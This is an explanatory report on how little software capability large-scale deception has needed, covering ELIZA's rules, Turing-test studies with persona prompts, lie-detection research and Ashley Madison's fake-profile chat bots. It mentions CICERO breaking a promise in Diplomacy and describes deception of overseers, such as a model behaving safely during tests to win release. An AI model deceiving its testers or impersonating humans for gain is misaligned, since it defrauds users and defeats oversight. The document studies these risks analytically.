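# How little capability successful deception at scale has historically required

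## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Automated deception is the use of computer programs or scripts to make people believe false things. A script is a fixed text or set of rules that determines what a program or a human worker says next. The practice is about as old as conversational software. In the 1960s ELIZA, a program that rephrased users' typed sentences as questions, convinced some of them that a person was answering. Since then operators (the people, companies or groups that run a bot, script or model to deceive) have reached very large numbers of people with automated dating profiles, fake social media accounts and stock emails about unclaimed fortunes, mostly without needing advanced software.

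Writing on AI safety usually associates the danger of deception with highly capable systems. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, list deception among the dangerous capabilities of new AI systems, alongside cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, and want regulators to treat systems capable of it as high-risk or worse. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, go further, holding that a system can deceive only if it can perceive the world and itself, plan, and carry out a deception. They expect the risk to grow exponentially as models reason better. Some developers' safety frameworks likewise call for extra safeguards once a model passes a set level of ability. Yet a bot that sends stock lines to strangers can fool them without planning anything. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, on a 1990s chatbot contest, raises the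 same mismatch when it asks how programs with "patently low technology" could have fooled the judges.

### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some end other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals, as long as it regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human. The word "systematically" excludes accidents. Chen and colleagues also leave intention out of their definition. They treat a chatbot's invented citation as an error when it comes from missing information, and as deception only when the falsehood recurs reliably and gives the system some advantage.

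The definition can cover a script if the script and its operator are counted together as the deceiver. Park and colleagues wrote it for learned deception, in which training has pushed a system towards an outcome such as winning a game. One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, which promised to defend England after it had agreed with Germany to attack. A script has learned nothing and has no goal of its own, so the goal is the operator's. One could object that this changes the subject, since nobody doubted that a fraudster with a mailing list can fool people. The objection is right against anyone who uses dating bots as evidence of what a model might do of its own accord. It matters much less for harm to the public, because the victim loses the money whether the lie came from a person or a program.

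Deception of overseers needs separate treatment for the same reason. It means a model misleading the people who test, monitor or direct it, for instance by behaving safely during tests so that they release it. A tester looks for deception and can run the same test a thousand times. A lonely man on a dating site does neither, so a bot that fools him is poor evidence about what would fool a tester.

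An email that falsely claims to come from the recipient's bank is deception. Persuasion is the broader category of changing what someone believes or does, by true or false means. A leaflet that gets a smoker to quit by printing accurate death rates persuades without deceiving. Manipulation exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses, with or without falsehoods. A shop whose sale really does end at midnight manipulates its customers if it flashes a countdown beside the price to stop them thinking it over. If the sale never ends, the countdown is also deceptive. These distinctions affect what an experiment can show, because researchers who watch a chatbot shift opinions with accurate arguments are measuring persuasion and learn little about deception.

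Model capability means what the software itself can do, as distinct from the money, labour, accounts and access of the people running it. Chen and colleagues correctly write that AI systems become more able to deceive as they "gain more access and resources", but those additions don't themselves make the software more capable. A program that posts one fixed sentence from 50,000 accounts is no more capable than the same program posting it from five. The distinction is less clear in one case, where a capable model does work that the operator would otherwise have paid people to do, because its capability then replaces labour.

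### Three claims of different strength

The claim has three versions that sound alike but need quite different evidence. The weak version is that low capability can be enough to deceive many people. The moderate version is that more capability adds little harm. The strong version is that deception risk is nearly independent of capability.

A single well-documented case establishes the weak claim, provided the records show how simple the program was and how many people believed it. History supplies many such cases, but they are much weaker evidence for the moderate claim, which concerns how much difference a better program would have made to the same operator with the same budget and audience. Horse-drawn ploughs fed whole countries, but that doesn't show that tractors added little. To test the moderate claim, someone has to use weaker and stronger tools for the same job and see whether the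 results are similar. Failing that, one can identify what limited an operation and ask whether a better program would have removed that limit.

The strong claim requires that flat result for every kind of deception and at levels of capability that no operator has yet had. One clear case in which a stronger model does far more damage would disprove the strong claim but not the weak one.

### Where capability could enter

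A simple piece of accounting helps to locate the disagreement:

harm = people reached × share who respond × share of those who are taken in × loss per person

Suppose a scammer emails 1,000,000 people, posing as a parcel company. One per cent, or 10,000 people, reply. Two per cent of those, or 200 people, believe the story and pay. Each loses $500, so the total harm is $100,000.

A more capable model could increase all four factors. It might reword each email to get past spam filters, tailor the opening line to draw more replies, answer awkward questions well enough that fewer people drop out, or keep victims' trust long enough for them to pay twice. Because the factors multiply, modest gains compound, and a 10 per cent increase in each raises the harm by 46 per cent. This compounding is a reason to worry about capability, but money and circumstance affect the same four factors. The operator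 can buy a longer address list, the email provider can tighten its filter, and a victim who has only $80 cannot pay $500, however capable the model is.

The multiplication also assumes that nothing else runs out. Suppose the operator can collect money only through bank accounts opened in other people's names, and the banks close them after they have received a total of $20,000. The harm then stays at $20,000 even with a longer list, a better opening or a more convincing conversation. The accounts are the bottleneck, meaning the input that limits how much deception an operation achieves, so that more of anything else adds little.

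Now suppose instead that bank accounts are plentiful but staff can answer only 1,000 of the 10,000 replies. The takings fall to $10,000. A program that answers every reply raises them to $100,000, even if it is no more convincing than the staff. So the moderate claim holds for an operation short of bank accounts but may fail for one short of labour. It might still hold in the second case, because a fixed script might answer the replies as well as an advanced model would.

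Uplift, or marginal risk, is the harm users can do with a model beyond what they could do without it. In the understaffed operation, the model's uplift is $90,000 compared with human workers and zero compared with a script that does equally well.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's safety framework requires added safeguards. A developer that sets one for deception assumes that uplift rises noticeably near that level.

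The formula suits fraud best. When deception damages an election or a public consultation, "loss per person" has no obvious unit, and the person deceived may be a single official who believes that thousands of citizens have written in. The formula also omits time, which a much older measure includes.

*How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (Weizenbaum, 1962), a magazine article written a few years before Weizenbaum published ELIZA, describes a simple program for the board game gomoku. It starts from a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that behaviour looks intelligent to observers while they cannot see how it comes about. Once they can, they often feel a little fooled. Weizenbaum inferred that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is trying to fool some observers for some time. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes his resulting measure as the percentage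 of exposed observers whom the program fools, multiplied by the time they take to catch on.

By that measure, a program that fools 80 per cent of people for five minutes scores the same as one that fools 10 per cent for forty minutes, although the two are useful to an operator for very different purposes. Five minutes is long enough to get someone to click on a link, but too short for a courtship that has to last until the victim sends money. The capability a deception requires will therefore depend on how long the false belief must last.

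Weizenbaum meant the yardstick at least partly as mockery, since in the same passage he gives the highest IQs to programs so tangled that their own authors lose track of them. Still, none of its terms refer to how the program works. Shrager concludes that Weizenbaum was interested in the users and how they interpreted a simple algorithm. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, credits him with moving the debate from whether machines could be intelligent to how easily computers can mislead people.

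### Why people are easy to mislead

The best-known explanation for why people are easy to deceive is truth-default theory. Levine, a communication researcher, summarises it in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* as the idea that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and that without a trigger they do not even consider doubting it. He first saw this as lazy thinking but came to see it as useful, because communication could not function without it and most people are honest most of the time. The drawback is that a liar who triggers no suspicion meets no resistance. On this view, a crude program need not be convincing if it avoids looking odd for as long as its operator needs.

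Even when people do stop to judge whether someone is lying, they judge badly. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell strangers' lies from truths on the spot and without aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, and recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than laypeople who judged the same messages.

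Two smaller results in the same analysis are relevant to scripts. Judges found it slightly harder to tell lies from truths when speakers had prepared what they said, and people talking with a speaker rated that speaker as more truthful than onlookers did. A script is a lie prepared in advance, and a program that chats benefits from the higher ratings that conversation partners give. The 54 per cent figure doesn't belong in the harm formula, though, because the judges risked nothing by believing a stranger in a laboratory. The 53 per cent of lies they believed is weak evidence of how many people would part with money.

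The main criticism of the figure is that it comes from snap judgments. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or third parties. Sanchez takes such findings to mean that the laboratory results do not apply to everyday life. If a friend's warning or a bank statement exposes a lie, more fluent writing does little to help a program deceive, though a stronger model might also forge some of the outside evidence.

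Truth-default theory has critics. Street argues that people make informed guesses rather than defaulting to belief, and that they rely on what they know of the context because a speaker's behaviour offers so few clues. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Skeptic, also rejects the default, and attributes episodes of mass credulity to faults in mental mechanisms that otherwise work well.

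The clearest problem for the theory is how people judge news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants from 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they erred more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones. Being asked to rate accuracy may itself have made participants suspicious, so the finding does not show how people read news when nobody asks them to judge it. The finding fits Street's emphasis on context, since many people expect the news to mislead them.

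Both accounts allow an operator to benefit from choosing where to deceive people. Bond and DePaulo observe that liars who can choose their setting should pick the one where their targets are most trusting, and the operator of a crude program usually has that choice. For example, a friendly message on a dating site reaches someone who joined hoping to get one, while readers half expect a headline from an unknown account to be a lie.

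## ELIZA and what Turing tests have measured since

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s for people typing at a terminal connected to a shared mainframe. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. The rules are public and short, so readers can see exactly how little the program needed to keep a conversation going. The number of people it fooled is much harder to establish, because nobody counted until researchers tested it in controlled experiments about sixty years later.

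### How ELIZA produced its replies

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains the program's method with the example of a foreigner who understands only "I am" in the sentence "I am very unhappy these days". Wanting to seem interested, he asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" He can do this without knowing what "unhappy" means, by using a template that cuts the sentence after "I am" and putting a stock opening in front of the rest.

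ELIZA applies this trick through keywords. The program scans a sentence from left to right, swaps words such as "my" and "your", and records each word that appears in its dictionary. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about 50 keywords. Some keywords have a rank, and the highest-ranked one in the sentence determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind. The reply can then be a question about who that is. "Computer" and "machine" have the highest rank in the DOCTOR script, so a user who mentions either gets a question such as whether computers worry them.

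Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are patterns that cut the sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule has its own reassembly rules, templates for a reply that can reuse those parts. The program tries the patterns in order until one fits, then fills in the next template in the rotation.

In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program handles it as follows:

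1. It reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it deletes "Well" and the comma.
2. It finds the keyword "my" and changes it to "your". It also changes "me" to "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It tries the first pattern for "my", which requires a family word such as "mother" after "your". "Boyfriend" is not on the list, so the pattern fails.
4. It tries the second pattern, which requires only the word "your" with anything before or after it. This fits, and the third part of the sentence is now "boyfriend made you come here".
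5. It takes the first template for that pattern, which is "your" followed by the third part, and prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE".

The reply reads like a therapist repeating a patient's words to draw her out. The same sentence also triggers the memory device. When "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program fills in one of four extra templates, chosen at random, and stores the result. Near the end of the conversation the user types only "Bullies", which contains no keyword. ELIZA then prints a stored sentence, asking whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come. By then she had also typed sentences about "my mother" and "my father", but the program releases its stored sentences oldest first. A queue and a counter produced this reply, which is the most impressive moment in the transcript because the therapist seems to have connected the boyfriend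 with the bullying.

If a sentence has no keyword and the memory device doesn't produce a reply, the program uses a stock remark. DOCTOR has four, including "Please go on" and "I am not sure I understand you fully".

The transcript also shows ELIZA rotating through its templates. The pattern for family words has four templates, and the user triggers it four times. The replies appear in the order the script lists them, starting with "Tell me more about your family". A fifth mention would have repeated the first reply.

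This can now be checked against the program itself. Lane, Hay and colleagues restored a version of the original code, found among Weizenbaum's papers, and got it running in December 2024 on an emulated 1960s mainframe (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). The program and its supporting functions come to about 2,600 lines, and it crashes if the user types a number. With the 1966 script, it reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the recovered version lacks a feature that the 1966 paper describes. So the program's half of the transcript is essentially genuine, given what the user typed.

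### Why the therapist's role hid the gaps

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can act as if they know almost nothing about the world. A program this simple would fail quickly in a role that requires such knowledge, such as a travel agent's. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats.

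The patient makes that assumption herself, and Weizenbaum saw that the program relied heavily on it. Users credited ELIZA with background knowledge and insight, and when a reply was odd, they defended that impression by interpreting the reply in a more complicated way. He did not expect them to do this forever, because the impression might collapse once their excuses became too many or contradicted each other. The therapist's role delays the collapse because it makes so many replies excusable.

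Weizenbaum reports that ELIZA worked best when somebody first told the user to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist. This instruction changed how the user interpreted everything the program printed, without changing the program itself. Shrager recounts that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel became interested in ELIZA in the late 1960s because users had to make sense of a chatbot's turns themselves, yet came away feeling that they had had a real conversation. Shrager adds that this is normal, because people constantly interpret what they encounter, and misinterpretations are common and usually easy to correct.

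### What the anecdotes support

The best-known story about ELIZA concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. He first told it in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). She had watched him work on the program and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences while he watched, she asked whether he would mind leaving the room. He writes that "of course" she knew she was talking to a machine.

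The secretary therefore had at most an illusion of understanding, now called the ELIZA effect, and did not mistake the program for a person. Berry and Ciston (2024), who have searched the archives for her, quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's definition of the effect as people's tendency to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of words that computers put together. It is unclear whether the secretary did even that. Someone typing about private matters may want her boss out of the room even if she doesn't think the computer understands her.

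The story of Weizenbaum's secretary has also become more dramatic in retelling. She asks a polite question in the 1967 version, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* she "insisted" that he leave. Later writers have often merged her with the "young lady" of the published conversation, though there is no evidence that they were the same person. Berry and Ciston found earlier drafts of that conversation in which the user's lines differ, and hand-edited records suggesting that Weizenbaum tidied it up, probably combining several sessions. They discussed whether the women were composites or inventions, but they accept that a real secretary used the system and have since said that they believe they know her name.

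The other famous story involves a version of ELIZA that Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote from Weizenbaum's article. His colleague Daniel Bobrow reported in 1968 that a company executive had sat down at a teletype connected to this program, thinking it linked him to Bobrow at home. The executive wanted to use the computer, and the program replied with a therapist's questions. He eventually telephoned Bobrow to ask why Bobrow was being so rude. The executive did mistake a program for a person, but the replies did little to persuade him, because he had believed from the start that Bobrow was at the other end.

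Weizenbaum also wrote in the 1966 paper that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many there were, how long they talked or what they had been told beforehand. Shrager describes his draft plan for experiments on how users understand and misunderstand the program, but Weizenbaum never ran them. The early record thus shows that the illusion was possible, which is all the weak claim about capability requires of a single case, but not that it was common.

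PARRY, a program from the early 1970s, was given something closer to a proper test. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had worked with Weizenbaum, wrote it to model paranoia. It played a paranoid patient and, unlike ELIZA, kept track of something like beliefs and moods. Psychiatrists interviewed the program and real patients by teletype, and Colby's group then asked other psychiatrists to pick out the program from the transcripts. They were right about half the time, as they would have been by guessing.

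The result is striking because the judges were professionals, but the role helped here too, since PARRY only had to pass as a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Such a patient can dodge questions, change the subject and take offence for no reason, so a reply that would expose another program looks like a symptom. The psychiatrists who judged transcripts also couldn't ask follow-up questions.

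In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media historian Simone Natale builds a general account around cases like these. He uses "banal deception" to mean the mild, everyday illusions that people help to sustain because they find them useful or pleasant. For example, someone who thanks a voice assistant knows it is software, but talks to it as if it were a person because that makes it easier to use. Natale contrasts this with deliberate fraud, in which the victim would stop cooperating at once if he knew the truth.

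The idea fits the secretary better than the executive, who gained nothing from his mistake and was annoyed by it. It also stretches the word "deception". By Park and colleagues' definition, nobody has deceived a user who merely enjoys the pretence and has no false belief, any more than a novelist deceives a reader. But a user who begins by playing along may come to believe, falsely, that the program understands her. An operator who wants her trust then has less to do, because she supplies part of the illusion herself.

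### ELIZA in controlled tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell a machine from a person. Researchers have since used many versions of the game, now known as the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of Turing tests with ELIZA as a baseline. They included it partly to check whether any program could fool their judges, in which case the tests would reveal little about newer programs.

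Jones and Bergen (2024) used the simpler, two-party version of the test in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people online and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group acted as human witnesses, who each tried to persuade their judge that they were human. Each judge in the other four groups questioned one witness for five minutes, then decided whether the witness was human. The witness was a person, ELIZA, or one of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Judges identified ELIZA as human 22 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 50 per cent, GPT-4 54 per cent, and real people 67 per cent.

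The paper's title slightly overstates these results. Jones and Bergen count GPT-4 as passing because 54 per cent is not significantly different from 50. But the judges accepted real people significantly more often than they accepted GPT-4, so as a group they could tell the two apart to some extent. The judges were also suspicious enough that a third of the human witnesses failed to convince them, even though those witnesses were trying to seem human.

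The gaps between the programs matter more for the question of capability than any pass mark. GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points higher than ELIZA but only four points higher than GPT-3.5. The four-point gap is not statistically significant, although groups of about 100 people are too small to reliably detect a modest difference. A generation of progress therefore made little visible difference when both language models were given the same instructions.

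The three-party test is harder for a machine, because the judge talks to a person and a program side by side and has to decide which is the person. A score of 50 per cent means that judges can't tell them apart. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 such games, played by university students and paid online participants. Judges picked ELIZA over the real person 23 per cent of the time. When the instructions said little more than that the model was in a Turing test, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4o 21 per cent of the time and its newer GPT-4.5 36 per cent. GPT-4.5 reached 73 per cent when the researchers gave it a persona, so judges chose it well over twice as often as the human.

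Jones and Bergen published a fuller version in 2026, with a replication in which 205 new participants talked for fifteen minutes instead of five. Dolan (2026) gives the figures in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The table compares the results of the three designs.

| Test | ELIZA | Models without a persona | Models with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party, 5 minutes | 22% | – | GPT-3.5 50%, GPT-4 54% |
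| Three-party, 5 minutes | 23% | GPT-4o 21%, GPT-4.5 36%, LLaMa-3.1 38% | LLaMa-3.1 56%, GPT-4.5 73% |
| Three-party, 15 minutes | 17% | – | LLaMa-3.1 56%, GPT-5 59% |

ELIZA's score dropped slightly when the conversation tripled in length, while the score of LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, stayed the same. This would be expected if a weak program runs out of plausible replies and a strong one does not, but the drop is small and the participants were different people. The result is relevant to Weizenbaum's own measure of an illusion, which included how long it lasts as well as how many people have it.

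Alert judges, then, usually catch a weak program. ELIZA's 23 per cent score doesn't quite show that it still fools nearly a quarter of them, because a judge who isn't paying attention and picks at random will choose ELIZA half the time. The score would have been the same if 46 per cent of the judges had picked at random and the rest had spotted the program.

### How much the persona did

In the persona prompt, the researchers told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. In the two-party test, they used a similar prompt, telling the models to be brief, make occasional spelling mistakes, not take the game too seriously and not know too much. Many of these instructions require a capable model to hide what it can do. The researchers also delayed the replies so that the model wouldn't type faster than a person, gave it a name and a city, and told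 it about recent news that its training data didn't cover.

These additions had large effects. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points, while without it the model scored only 13 points above ELIZA. The effect of prompting was even clearer in Jones and Bergen's earlier exploratory study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). ELIZA did better than GPT-3.5 and better than GPT-4 under several of its prompts, but GPT-4 reached 49.7 per cent with the best prompt, over 855 games. A year later, GPT-3.5 reached 50 per cent with an adapted version of that prompt.

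The model still matters. The persona prompt helps only a program that can follow it, which ELIZA could not, and under the same persona GPT-4.5 scored 17 points higher than LLaMa-3.1. The comparison between GPT-4o and ELIZA also needs care, because the researchers tested GPT-4o only without a persona. Its score of 21 per cent shows that a polite, well-informed assistant is easy to spot, but it is little evidence of how GPT-4o would have done with better instructions.

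ELIZA's DOCTOR script gives it the persona of a therapist, which suits a user who has come to talk to one. The judges in these experiments had come to identify a machine, and many of them made small talk about daily life. A stranger who answers every remark with a question about one's feelings seems odd in that setting. The tests therefore show how ELIZA performs outside the therapy setting Weizenbaum designed for it.

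In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen remarks that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. Until recently, this left the operator with the important job of writing the persona. A test from May 2026 suggests that newer models can write it too. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it for a suitable prompt. They used its prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. Much like Jones and Bergen's prompt, it called for incomplete sentences, hesitation and the occasional evasive reply.

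The test was in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for the model because its training data contain much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. The sample is too small to show that judges were at chance, since the result is also compatible with judges being right almost two-thirds of the time. Matching the length of the human's answers may also have helped the model. Still, the model did at least respectably without a human writing its persona, and in this case greater capability replaced some of the operator's work.

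Many of the Finnish judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They relied on it in 23 of their question-by-question verdicts, and only two of those were correct. The clue would have worked against an older model with a textbook style. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the tested model benefited from a mismatch between what it could do and what people believed it could do. Weak programs can benefit from such a mismatch too. ELIZA's first users had never seen a computer hold a conversation, so they had no idea what a fake one would look like.

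### Judges who know what to look for

Judges in all these experiments know in advance that they may be talking to a program, which in Levine's terms triggers suspicion before the first message arrives. Jones and Bergen infer that their figures are probably a lower bound on how often people would mistake a program for a person in ordinary life, where few are on the lookout. This is reasonable, and it matters most for crude programs, which close attention is most likely to expose. Suspicious judges already pick GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human more often than they pick the real person, so inattention can't raise its success rate as much. Inattention could therefore narrow the gap between ELIZA and a modern model considerably, though these tests can't show by how much.

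The bound applies only to convincing someone that they are talking to a person. A fraudster must still persuade the victim to send money, and the request may make the victim suspicious again. Turing tests cover only the first step of a fraud, and a program's capability might matter more or less in the later ones.

How often people mistake a machine for a person varies with the medium and the audience. *Who are you?* (2026) summarises an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of those with a bot. People detect machines more often in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and talk, found that human judges were right about 73 per cent of the time overall and recognised about 84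 per cent of the dialogues with a machine. An operator who can keep the conversation to text therefore has an easier task, and most dating sites and social networks allow this.

Software can do some of the judging too. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models read pairs of text dialogues and picked the one in which both parties were human. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was right about 78 per cent of the time. Even convincing text therefore contains clues, which a website's operator could look for across millions of conversations. The operator's task would be harder than the benchmark, because real accounts don't come in pairs with exactly one human in each. If one account in a hundred were a bot, a detector that was right 78 per cent of the time about bots and people alike would flag about 28 genuine users for every bot it caught.

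## Ashley Madison's automated female profiles

Ashley Madison, a Toronto-based site for people seeking affairs, used fake female profiles for years to get men to pay. A dating site's owner can search members' messages for signs of bots, but has little reason to when the bots are its own. In August 2015, a hacker group called the Impact Team published the company's source code, part of its member database and many of its managers' emails, which let outsiders see how the fake profiles worked. As far as the code shows, the bots were simpler than ELIZA, which at least built its replies from what the user had typed.

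### How the bots worked

Men could join for free but had to buy credits to send a message or start a chat. The company called its fake profiles "angels" or "hosts", and the programs that sent messages in their names "engagers". Engagers were meant to turn "guests", men who had not yet paid, into customers.

The journalist Annalee Newitz examined the site's leaked code in Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots*. The chat program had a list of 29 opening lines. Six were just "hi", and the rest included "how r u?", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". None was longer than five words. If the man answered, the program could send a prepared remark about enjoying "kinky chat" or about having slept with friends' boyfriends when she was younger. Newitz found no further conversation in the code, although the leak may have been incomplete.

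The programmers took more care over when and where the bots appeared. They randomised the starting times so that the bots wouldn't all turn up at once, and they wanted a chat bot for every state or province that had male guests. Many members could receive an approach every few minutes. Bots also emailed new straight male members on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. The programmers exempted the bots from the site's spam sweeps, which would otherwise have removed them.

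People had to make the profiles. *Scammers and Spammers* (Kushner, 2016) describes a former employee, Doriana Silva, who sued the company for $20 million, saying she had injured herself creating more than 1,000 of them. The company countersued, and both sides dropped their cases in early 2015. Staff took photographs from profiles that real members had abandoned at least two years earlier. Emails in Gizmodo's *The Fembots of Ashley Madison* show a manager forbidding a colleague to reuse photographs, even in different states, because members travelled and might notice. She also asked for something personal in most profiles and for varied answers about ethnicity. The company tried to automate this work, but in 2013 the chief executive, Noel Biderman, complained that the automated process was slower, more expensive and worse than hiring people to write profiles by hand.

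### From sign-up to first payment

Christopher Russell, a 40-year-old bar owner in Maryland who was going through a divorce, told Kushner that he saw an advertisement, opened a free account and browsed the women's profiles. Soon afterwards he got an alert that a woman had viewed his profile. Her photograph was blurred, and he had to buy credits to see more or contact her. More approaches arrived every day until he gave in and paid $100 for 1,000 credits.

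He spent them on replies and virtual gifts, but the women who had approached him didn't write back. "I just figured they're not interested anymore," he told Kushner. After a few months he stopped logging in. Russell later joined a class action against the company, but Top Class Actions reports only that he now thinks the messages probably came from bots. His story matches the design in the code, but it doesn't prove that bots wrote to him.

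The bots were also designed not to reply once a man had paid. The blog Fabius Maximus (2015) quotes Newitz's account of an email in which a company analyst, Haze Deng, calculated how men spent their credits. On average they paid to message 16 to 18 female profiles, about 35 per cent of which were bots. A typical customer therefore sent about six paid messages to programs that would never answer. Deng thought this reasonable, since a bot that didn't reply couldn't lead a man on indefinitely.

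The one exception seems to have been a separate bot in the code for men who bought a $250 "guaranteed affair". It chatted with them, urged them to buy more credits and then passed them to an "affiliate", which Newitz thought was probably an outside company supplying a real person.

### How many men the bots reached

The most widely repeated numbers about Ashley Madison come from a misreading of its leaked database. On 26 August 2015 Newitz reported that only about 12,000 of the site's 5.5 million female profiles seemed to belong to real, active women. The estimate relied on columns of dates that Newitz wrongly took to show when members had last checked their messages or used the chat. HuffPost Canada (2015) repeated another result of this misreading, that 20.2 million men had opened their inboxes but only 1,492 women had.

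Newitz published a correction five days later, after two readers pointed to the relevant parts of the source code. The columns recorded when a bot had last contacted each member, so they did not show how many women used the site.

| Accounts with a date in the column | First reading | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| About 20.2 million men, 1,492 women | Had checked their inbox | Had received mail from a bot |
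| About 11 million men, 2,409 women | Had used the chat | Had received a chat from a bot |

Later writers introduced a second confusion. *The Rise of Speculative Devices* (Light 2016) gives the exact totals for men, 20,269,675 and 11,030,920, but describes them as counts of messages and chats. Newitz wrote in a correction that 20 million of 31 million men received bot mail. This must be right, because the database kept only the latest date for each account, so counting those dates gives the number of accounts that bots contacted at least once. Bots presumably sent many more messages than that. The number of individual men may have been somewhat lower, since the site didn't verify email addresses and one man could open several accounts.

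The same database marked 70,572 accounts as hosts, of which 70,529 were female and 43 male. The US Federal Trade Commission later reported that the site had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. The leaked total may include profiles the company had already retired.

### What the bots earned

Internal documents linked the bots to about 80 per cent of first purchases. Uproxx's *Ashley Madison's Army Of Fembots Pulled In 80 Percent Of New Business* divides this into 59 per cent of buyers who paid after a bot had contacted them and 21 per cent who paid to message a fake profile. The 59 per cent is weaker evidence than the 21 per cent that the bots caused the sale, because bots had emailed about two-thirds of all male accounts and so had reached many men who would have paid anyway. In Salon's *Ashley Madison's fembot fantasy* (2015), Newitz more definitely attributes the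 purchases to men trying to contact a bot or reading a message from one.

The company had better evidence of its own from Canada, where it switched the bots off in early 2011. Revenue fell sharply, and so did the share of guests who became customers. Both recovered when the company switched the bots back on 14 months later, with revenue rising from roughly $60,000 a month to $110,500. Two executives discussed the figures in April 2012, and Gizmodo's *One Chart That Shows How Much Money Ashley Madison Made Using Bots* reproduces them.

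On those figures, the bots brought in a little under half of the revenue. The company had no comparison group and may have changed other things at the same time, but a fall and then a rise that both coincided with the switch are unlikely to be chance. Comparing crude bots with no bots shows that crude bots were lucrative, but not whether better ones would have earned more, which is what the moderate claim is about.

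### Denial, confirmation and the legal cases

Before the hack, the company had told California's attorney general that any bots on the site were the work of outside fraudsters. It later attacked the analysis in Newitz's first article. *Ashley Madison and women* (Reisinger, 2015) reports the company's statement that women had sent more than 2.8 million messages in the previous week and that the site had 1.2 paying men for every active woman. The company was right that Newitz had misread the data, but neither figure rebutted the charge that it ran bots.

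Ashley Madison's new executives confirmed in July 2016 that the company had used automated female profiles. They had shared with Reuters a report that the company had commissioned from Ernst & Young. According to Fortune (2016), the report found that the company's programs had impersonated women and started conversations with paying men. The company had retired its American, Canadian and Australian bots in 2014 and the rest by late 2015, although some American users exchanged messages with foreign bots until late 2015. Gizmodo's *FTC Launches Investigation Into Ashley Madison, CEO Says 'Sorry'* quotes the new president, James Millership, as saying that bots were "widespread in the industry".

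That December the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleged that staff had built the profiles from the photographs and details of inactive members. The bots sent winks, automated replies and stock messages to members without credits, many of whom upgraded so they could answer. Only one of the five charges concerned fake profiles. The others covered weak data security and false promises about security and deleting accounts, so the penalty is a poor measure of the harm the bots did.

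The company paid a small penalty of $1.66 million, about 3.5 per cent of the site's estimated US revenue for 2015. The FTC (2016) obtained a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it once the company had paid $828,500. Another $828,500 went to 13 states and the District of Columbia. Fortune's *Ashley Madison Site Owner Paid $1.66 Million to Settle FTC Case* (2016) puts the full settlement at $17.5 million, most of which the authorities suspended because the company couldn't pay. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

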